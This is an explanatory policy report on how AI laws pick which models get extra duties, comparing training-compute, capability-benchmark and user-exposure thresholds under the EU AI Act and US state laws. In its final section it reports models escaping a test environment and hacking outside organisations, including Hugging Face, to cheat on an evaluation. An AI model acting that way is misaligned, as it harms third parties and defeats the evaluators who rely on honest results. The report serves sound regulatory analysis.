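# Exposure-based versus compute-based thresholds for triggering AI obligations

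## What a regulatory threshold does and what it can measure

Laws on artificial intelligence may require companies that build AI models or offer them to the public to test a model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, or tell users that they are talking to a machine. Few of these duties make sense for everyone who trains a model or runs a chatbot, so laws usually set a threshold, which compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and applies duties to whoever is above it. For AI, the main candidates for that quantity are the computation used to train a model, the model's test results, the number of people who use it, and how much any one person uses it.

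*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a working group prepared at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, describes a threshold as a "simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity with a set value, and entities above the value then face more scrutiny than entities below it. For example, it might compare a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, with 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Banking regulation also uses thresholds. A US bank with $250 billion or more in total consolidated assets counts as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve watches it more closely than it watches smaller banks.

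Thresholds can also exempt small companies from obligations. US businesses with annual gross revenue under $500,000, for example, fall below one of the thresholds in the Fair Labor Standards Act and are exempt from its recordkeeping duties on that basis. Both uses rest on proportionality, the idea that the burden on a company should match the risk it creates.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes a threshold's metric from its function. The metric is the quantity being measured. The function is what crossing the threshold leads to, which can be as light as a notice to the government or as heavy as a bar on releasing the model until extra safety measures are in place. A threshold with a light function can serve as an initial filter, a simple first test that selects models for closer examination without classifying them as dangerous. The distinction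 matters because a metric too crude to determine whether a company may release a model can still be good enough to determine which companies must notify the government.

### Why every AI threshold is a proxy

Legislators care about risk, which Koessler and colleagues define as the likelihood and severity of harm combined. Some industries set limits on risk directly. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Even these limits depend on estimates, which engineers make from historical data, models and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues argue that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

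AI laws use proxies, which are quantities that regulators measure because they cannot directly measure what they care about. Training compute is a proxy for risk because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. Each of these steps loses information. Knowing a model's capabilities does not show how many malicious people want to use it, how skilled they are, or how well society has prepared, and compute is itself only a proxy for capabilities. *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble and reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". User counts are a proxy too. A count of fifty million users measures how many people a fault in the system could affect, but it is not evidence that the system has a fault.

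Even with a perfect proxy, a threshold would impose duties at a single point, while most risks rise gradually. Two models that differ by one percent in training compute may have nearly identical capabilities, but if the threshold falls between them, only one developer has the duties.

A threshold can produce two kinds of error. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, treats a company as a false positive if it faces an audit too burdensome for the risk it poses, and as a false negative if it gets too little scrutiny for that risk. The same terms work for any duty. Suppose a law covered AI developers with more than a thousand employees. It could produce false negatives by missing small firms with very influential models. Bommasani and colleagues warn of this problem with size rules, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small entities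 can build such models. The law could also produce false positives by covering huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out.

With a given metric, moving the threshold mostly trades one error for the other. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones. Reducing both errors requires a better proxy, or a second one alongside the first. How much each error matters depends on the threshold's function. A false positive does little harm if the duty is a short notice to a regulator, but a great deal if it is a long delay before release.

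### Four families of threshold, and a quantity outside the list

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible metrics into four families and give each a parallel from an older field of law.

| Family | Example for AI | Parallel in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: properties of the company | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs |
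| Cost: resources spent on the model | Training compute | Clean Air Act permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| Model: properties of the finished model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in accessible parts of children's products |
| Impact: what happens after release | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU |

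Training compute belongs to the cost family, as does money spent on training. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a threshold of $100 million in training cost. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, belong to the model family, and user counts belong to the impact family. The parallels with thresholds in other areas of regulation are looser than these groupings. For example, tons of pollutant measure what a plant puts into the world, so they look more like a measure of impact than of cost.

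No family of thresholds is based on intensity of use, meaning how much one person uses a service, in hours, messages or days in a row. Bommasani and colleagues come closest when they write that impact grows with the type of usage as well as the amount, but their example of type is a model that helps decide who gets a job or a home, rather than a person who talks to a chatbot all evening. Ordinary user counts don't capture intensity either. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes counting the users who send more than N requests to a model within a set time, such as a month. Someone who sends just over N requests and someone who sends a thousand times as many each add one to the total.

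In a hypothetical example, one chatbot has a million users who each spend six minutes a day on it, and another has 25,000 users who each spend four hours. Both take up 100,000 hours of human time a day. A threshold of half a million users would cover only the first chatbot, while a threshold of three hours a day per user would cover only the second.

### Three practical tests

Bommasani and colleagues propose that policymakers choosing a metric start from the aim of the rule, then consider when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

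The metrics differ most clearly in when they become known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and often does so for its own budget. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. A developer that knows early that a rule will cover it can prepare, and some duties are hard to impose late. For example, a company can hardly follow rules on handling training data if it learns only after deployment that they applied. Intensity of use becomes known last, one session at a time, but this is soon enough for duties that apply during a session, such as a rule that a chatbot must suggest a break after three hours.

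Each quantity is difficult to measure for a different reason. Fairly authoritative methods exist for adding up training compute, but the accounting gets complicated when developers train one model on the outputs of another. There is no settled view on which evaluations deserve trust. A service that requires registration can easily count its users. Counting is harder when other companies build a model into their own products through an API, because one paying customer may represent thousands of people. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may not know how many people use it. Measuring hours of use raises smaller questions, such as whether a chat window left open counts as use and how to treat one person with two accounts.

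Outside checks matter because companies have a motive to conclude that a law does not cover them. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, that a law may achieve little if each company alone decides whether it is covered. An independent laboratory can rerun a capability test if it has access to the model. Verifying training compute requires someone who can monitor the computing facilities, such as the firm that operates them. Whoever runs the service holds the usage figures, which Röttger and colleagues consider "very difficult, if not impossible" for third parties to reconstruct. Intensity of use is surely just as hard to reconstruct, and measuring it requires records of individual people, which raises a privacy problem that a headcount mostly avoids.

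None of the quantities does well on every criterion. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which urges the machine-learning conference to help settle such disputes, notes that regulators can measure training compute reliably but it may track risk badly, while usage statistics can track risk well but may be hard to obtain. Some of the researchers it surveys defend compute thresholds if regulators design them well, some reject them, and some accept them only in combination with measures closer to risk. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) adds to the three practical tests that a good definition should be hard to circumvent.

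### Hazard and exposure

The metrics are proxies for different parts of risk. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to produce harm. Risk also includes how likely and how severe the harm is. A model that can explain how to make a toxin is a hazard even when nobody outside the laboratory can access it.

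Exposure describes who encounters a hazard, and how much. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) borrows the concept from climate science, where analysts break risk down into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. A flood on an empty plain, for example, is a hazard with little exposure. For AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines exposure as the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". A narrower definition, consisting of reach (the number of people who directly use a system in a given period) and intensity, is more useful for thresholds. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who merely read an article that a model wrote from reach, because otherwise every internet user would count and the number would no longer distinguish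 one model from another.

Training compute and capability evaluations are meant to measure hazard, while user counts and hours of use are meant to measure exposure. How the two combine depends on the harm. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one user may be enough, and the victims need never have used the model. A slight political slant in a chatbot's answers matters little among a few hundred users but could shift public opinion among a hundred million. Röttger and colleagues think harms of this second kind are less severe but almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree on how probable the catastrophic ones are. Other harms build up in a single heavy user, regardless of how many other people use the model.

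None of these metrics measures vulnerability, the third term from climate science. Four hours a day with a chatbot may affect a lonely thirteen-year-old differently from a healthy adult, but a measure of time spent counts both the same. Legislators who want to reflect the difference have to do so separately, usually with an age limit or special duties toward minors.

### Service-wide and per-user triggers

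Most of the thresholds so far are service-wide triggers, which bring a whole company or product under the rule once the measured quantity passes the threshold. The EU AI Act works this way for its most heavily regulated class of model, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

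A per-user trigger creates a duty toward one person, for example after three hours of use. It fits the California definition a little awkwardly because, although it sets a fixed value for a quantity, it measures one person's use and places the duty on the company. Whether a company has 500 users or 500 million, it owes the duty only to those whose sessions are long enough.

Such triggers matter most in chatbot laws. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that Newsom signed a set of bills in September 2026 to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. By then, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like social or emotional relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that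 all twelve apply to systems that hold ongoing conversations with users, though the products covered differ significantly by state. This test of coverage depends on what the product does and involves no threshold. For covered services, a per-user time trigger can then determine when a particular duty to a particular person begins.

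## The case for training compute

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which developers of general-purpose models have extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this choice. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" but still think it is the best quantity available for deciding which models regulators should look at first. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, takes much the same position. Both works defend compute only as an initial filter, and the argument for using it as more than that is much weaker.

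### Why compute

The argument starts from scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its loss, or prediction error. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, along with more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and so with greater risk. Heim and Koessler think part of that risk comes through exposure, because people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage. If that is right, compute gives a rough signal of reach as well as hazard long before anyone can count users.

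Capability does not rise as smoothly as loss falls. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps only reflect all-or-nothing scoring. The Institute for Law and AI article accepts that this may be true, but points out that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. Regulators can use compute to identify models that are probably among the stronger ones, but not to determine what those models can do.

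Developers can also estimate training compute before training begins, so a law can require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft.

Compute is also easy to calculate, and it is a single number that keeps its meaning over time, whereas benchmarks go out of date. Heim and Koessler think it is hard to manipulate too. A developer might lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, but with a given training method, less compute means a worse and therefore less risky model. Better methods let developers achieve more with less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction doesn't help a regulator much, because a capable model ends up below the threshold either way.

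Outsiders can check compute without learning trade secrets. A data centre operator can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

Finally, training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These figures assume an optimistic price for renting chips and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A fixed threshold protects small developers less over time, though, because computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after about seven years, and the same threshold would cover developers with a tenth of the budget.

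### What a filter may and may not decide

Heim and Koessler argue that because training compute is a crude metric, crossing a compute threshold should trigger only duties that cost little and are easy to reverse. These are notifying the government, testing the model for dangerous capabilities and assessing its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Some precautions, such as strong security, can begin at the compute threshold, as long as the developer may drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

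Environmental regulation already uses thresholds as an initial filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's threshold for online platforms also selects companies for a risk assessment, but it is based on the number of users, so a filter need not measure anything about the technology.

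Heim and Koessler accept that other metrics are better proxies for risk. They name direct risk estimates, capability evaluations and "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms, but all of these are harder to measure. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, once that is known, to catch the most widely used models. Their case for compute over these metrics is therefore mostly that it can be measured earlier and more easily. If capability tests became easy to run and reliable early in training, that case would be much weaker.

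They also think most AI duties should not depend on compute. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on where a company uses it, and a model of any size can infringe copyright or privacy. For the same reason, compute is a poor trigger for duties toward heavy users of a companion chatbot, whose risk depends on how they use it.

Compute thresholds are harder to justify for specialised models. AI tools for biology generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, and the quality of their data matters more. A threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for such models.

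Heim has since co-written *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research service with a narrower recommendation. He and his colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened. They propose using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and no longer want a threshold to track a particular level of capability over the years. This use of compute is easier to defend, but only if someone keeps updating the threshold.

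### How to calculate training compute

For many language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from the two steps of training on each token. First, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). Then the training software works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more.

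A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the figures that Meta published for its Llama 3.1 405B model, needs:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute also depends on the amount of training data, so the 70-billion-parameter model would cross the EU threshold too if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

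Repeated data counts each time the model trains on it. In one example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion training tokens. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For the many newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation should include only the active ones.

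A developer can instead calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the number of seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours. The chips averaged 50% of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, so the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

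### The EU's presumption and how a provider can contest it

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before the main training run, so a notification can arrive before the model exists. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider made it. Once the model meets the threshold, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

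A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast test results and details of the model's design. The most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. Pointing to safeguards does not work, because in the Commission's view a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider has to keep managing.

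The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If a provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the provider.

Heim and Koessler think the Act mostly uses compute in the way they recommend, but that the duty to reduce risks goes beyond what compute should be used for. They answer that codes of practice, which set out detailed ways for providers to comply, can vary the required safeguards according to test results. This is a reasonable reading, but a provider that crosses the threshold still takes on much more than paperwork, and it can't suspend its duties by disputing them.

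The right to contest softens the effect of a threshold that stays at 10^25 while models improve. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise over time, and it considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Providers of models slightly above 10^25 should therefore find it easier each year to avoid the classification, though they have to argue against it.

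### What counts toward the total

The AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation, which requires deciding what to count. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |
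| Generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces) that the public cannot access | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training existing models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate |
| Synthetic samples that the developer generates and then discards while selecting the best | Failed experiments, and separate models that score answers during training |

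For example, if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on only the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Developers could exploit some of the exclusions, such as the one for parent models.

Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but with a 30% error the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above it. A provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold must therefore keep monitoring its compute during training and afterwards. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

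Heim and Koessler would have preferred to count only pre-training, the large first run that gives a model its general abilities, because scaling laws describe that stage and because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times, which would require repeated recalculation. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Adding the compute used for fine-tuning and similar improvements therefore barely changes the total, even though these can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Erben and colleagues come closer to the Commission's approach by recommending that all computation that directly updates the released model's parameters be counted, with specific exclusions.

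Under a separate Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

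The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Under the formula above, the limit is roughly a third of the original number of training tokens, whatever the model's size. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large and presents the rule as preparation for the future.

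### The EU threshold in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, so the threshold, the duty to notify and the right to contest all remain. It amended Article 56, on codes of practice, to remove the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, but the Commission still assesses whether each code is adequate.

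The Commission can move the threshold by adopting a delegated act under Article 51(3), without new legislation from Parliament and the member states. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. If that many models pass it, the EU threshold no longer picks out only the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues have in mind.

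There are reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let developers build the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler would raise it if models just above it proved harmless, or if cheaper chips put too many small developers over it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the EU market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

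### Compute thresholds in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set the first government compute threshold for AI. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not directly require red-teaming, but the reporting requirement put strong pressure on companies to do it. The threshold's role was close to the pure filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. It was also aimed at future models, since by July 2024 no developer had officially reported reaching 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.

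California kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law covers developers of models that exceed this threshold, counting operations used in later fine-tuning. Every such developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

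SB 53's revenue threshold protects small companies more directly than a compute threshold does. But it brings back the problem with size rules, because a small company with a very capable model would have only the lighter duties. The law partly addresses this by still requiring that company to report incidents. Most duties on both sides of the revenue threshold concern disclosure, so SB 53 requires less of a developer than the EU does, and its compute threshold is ten times higher.

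New York's RAISE Act ended up with nearly the same design. The version the legislature passed in 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with tests of how much a developer had spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and amendments in 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The current text requires large developers to publish a safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

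### How closely outsiders can estimate compute

All these laws rely first on the developer's own compute figure. How well others can check it depends on what the developer has published. If the numbers of parameters and training tokens are public, as they are for Llama 3.1 405B, anyone can repeat the calculation in a minute.

Estimates based on hardware use are more prone to error, mainly because outsiders have to guess how efficiently the chips ran. Meta reported that training the same model took about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, that comes to about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, around 45% more than the 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula. The two estimates match if the chips ran at about 35%. Both are far enough above 10^25 that the difference between them has no legal effect.

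Many leading developers publish neither set of numbers. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, among developers of specialised reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or compute. For the rest, outsiders have to estimate compute from reports about data centres, prices, speed and test scores. Epoch AI, the research group whose database Heim and Koessler use, grades its estimates by confidence. The true figure should be within about a factor of three of the estimate for the best grade, a factor of ten for the middle grade, and a factor of thirty for the lowest.

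An error of that size matters only for models near a threshold. If the estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure lies between about 7 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25, and an outsider can't say whether the EU's presumption applies. If the estimate is 5 × 10^26, the presumption applies even if the estimate is ten times too high. Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about small differences in method because the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that pace, a threefold error amounts to less than ten months of growth.

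A regulator can estimate training compute better than an outside researcher because it can demand records. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware-based estimate with the parameter-based one, since a developer that falsified one would have to falsify the other to match. Undeclared training runs are harder to find, and for those they suggest monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

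## The case for testing what a model can do

Regulators care about training compute mainly because it is a rough indicator of what a model can do. They could instead test the model and base its provider's duties on the results. Formally, the EU AI Act already works this way. Under Article 51(1)(a) (reproduced on the legal website activeMind.legal), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". These include benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A model above the compute threshold in Article 51(2) is only presumed to meet this condition.

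Meeting the capability condition also triggers the duty to notify the Commission, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A provider that used half the threshold compute would still have to notify the Commission if its model matched the best models in capability. But Article 51 specifies no benchmarks or passing score, so a provider below 10^25 FLOP can't easily tell whether the law covers it.

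The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can leave the class because its competitors improved, even though it can still do everything it could before. This makes sense if society's defences improve as fast as the models do, but is harder to justify otherwise.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue that capabilities are a better proxy for risk than compute because the risks come from what a model can do. For example, a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. They propose using each kind of threshold for a different purpose.

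| Threshold | Job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Initial filter for closer scrutiny and some precautions | Furthest from risk |
| Capability | Main trigger for extra safety measures, including a pause | Leaves out who will misuse the model and how well society is prepared |
| Risk | Ideal basis for decisions, used for now mainly to help set capability thresholds | Estimates are unreliable |

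A risk threshold might state how much a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a company would first map the ways a model could lead to the harm. It would then estimate how capable the model must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. For biological weapons, this could be the point at which the model's instructions are good enough to make an attack much more likely. The company could release a model below that level, or one above it with adequate safeguards.

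Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had capability thresholds in their safety policies, but regulators had yet to use them. They also thought companies focused too much on whether a capability could cause a disaster and too little on how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict.

These company thresholds depend on whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, whereas the test in Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act compares the model with the best ones. The Act's test therefore works more like an initial filter with a better metric than like the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues describe.

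### How to turn test results into one score

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how a regulator could apply the Act's test. It was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

The regulator would first choose a varied set of benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted, public and cheap to run. As a rough guide, a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. It should also not be saturated, meaning that the three best models should not all be within one percentage point of the maximum score. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six:

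- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with ten answer options per question
- GPQA-diamond, whose science questions can take an expert over 30 minutes
- MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a set of maths problems
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks
- subsets of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, which test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine-learning problems

The next step is to combine the results using principal component analysis (PCA). Strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks and weak models badly, so a single number can capture much of the information in a table of results. PCA finds the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the models out as widely as possible. The squared weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread. This sum is the first principal component, which Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret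 as general capability.

Here is an invented example in which four models take three tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Virology | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 36 | 60 | −2.0 |
| B | 59 | 52 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 61 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 67 | 64 | 60 | 2.0 |

The averages are 60, 50 and 50. The standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores vary, are 5, 10 and 10. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation puts the tests on a common scale. Model D's knowledge score becomes (67 − 60) / 5 = 1.4, and its maths score becomes (64 − 50) / 10 = 1.4.

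Knowledge and maths scores are closely correlated in this table, while virology scores are unrelated to either. PCA therefore gives knowledge and maths a weight of about 0.71 each and virology a weight of zero. Model D's combined score is 0.71 × 1.4 + 0.71 × 1.4, or about 2.0.

Finally, the regulator picks a reference model that it considers just capable enough to warrant the heavier duties, and that model's score becomes the threshold. With model C as the reference, the threshold is 0. A new model with 63 in knowledge and 55 in maths would score about 0.8, so the law would cover it whatever its virology result.

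Model A ranks last overall but ties for first in virology, which might be the ability that matters most for safety. Real benchmark results are usually more closely correlated than these, but a single overall score can still fail to reveal a dangerous ability in one area.

### The score on real models

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models with the first four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation in results. They calculated each model's score from its benchmark results, written as fractions. They multiplied the GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, MMLU-Pro by 2.60, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, then added the four products and subtracted 5.25.

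In an illustration, the reference model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Eight models scored higher. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, so a capability test with this reference model would have excluded it, although the compute presumption covers it.

The four benchmarks had almost equal influence once the results were on a common scale, so a simple average would give a similar ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version of this average as an alternative. An average seems the better choice for a law, because providers and courts could follow it without learning PCA.

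The ranking was fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark reversed the order of only about 4% of pairs of models. This is reassuring about the overall order, but less so about models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and less than two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it above GPT-4o.

Most models would not need every test. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be exempt straight away, and the next stage would exempt models with low scores on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive agent tests. These cut-offs are illustrative too.

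### Adding tests for harmful behaviour

In a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model can be below the frontier in general ability and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines the capability score with safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful outputs or behaves dangerously.

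All general-purpose models would go through an inexpensive first stage of testing. It would include the capability benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee or stop a model that acts on its own. Models with high scores or warning signs would then face more thorough tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Models meant for sensitive uses like medical diagnosis would also face more thorough tests, whatever their general ability.

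Vanschoren does not settle whether a model must fail on both counts to be classified as posing systemic risk. If it must, the dual trigger would miss the weaker but dangerous models he wants to catch. If either count is enough, the trigger would catch them, but a weak model fits badly under Article 51(1)(a), so the Commission would probably have to use its separate power under Article 51(1)(b) to designate models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

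Safety benchmarks also partly measure safeguards. AILuminate tests how well a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help in 12 categories, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. A very capable model could score well because its developer trained it to refuse. Since safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class, a good safety result should not cancel a high capability score. A bad result is more useful, because it can bring a model into the class when its capability score would not.

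Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing quite mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage. A law could therefore rely on the dual trigger for some dangers sooner than for others.

### How reliable the tests are

Final test results are available only after training. Developers can test unfinished versions, but Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that predicting capabilities in advance remains difficult. Testing can also cause harm. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, to cheat on an evaluation. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Duties on security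 and safe testing therefore have to begin before the results are available, so the compute filter should trigger them.

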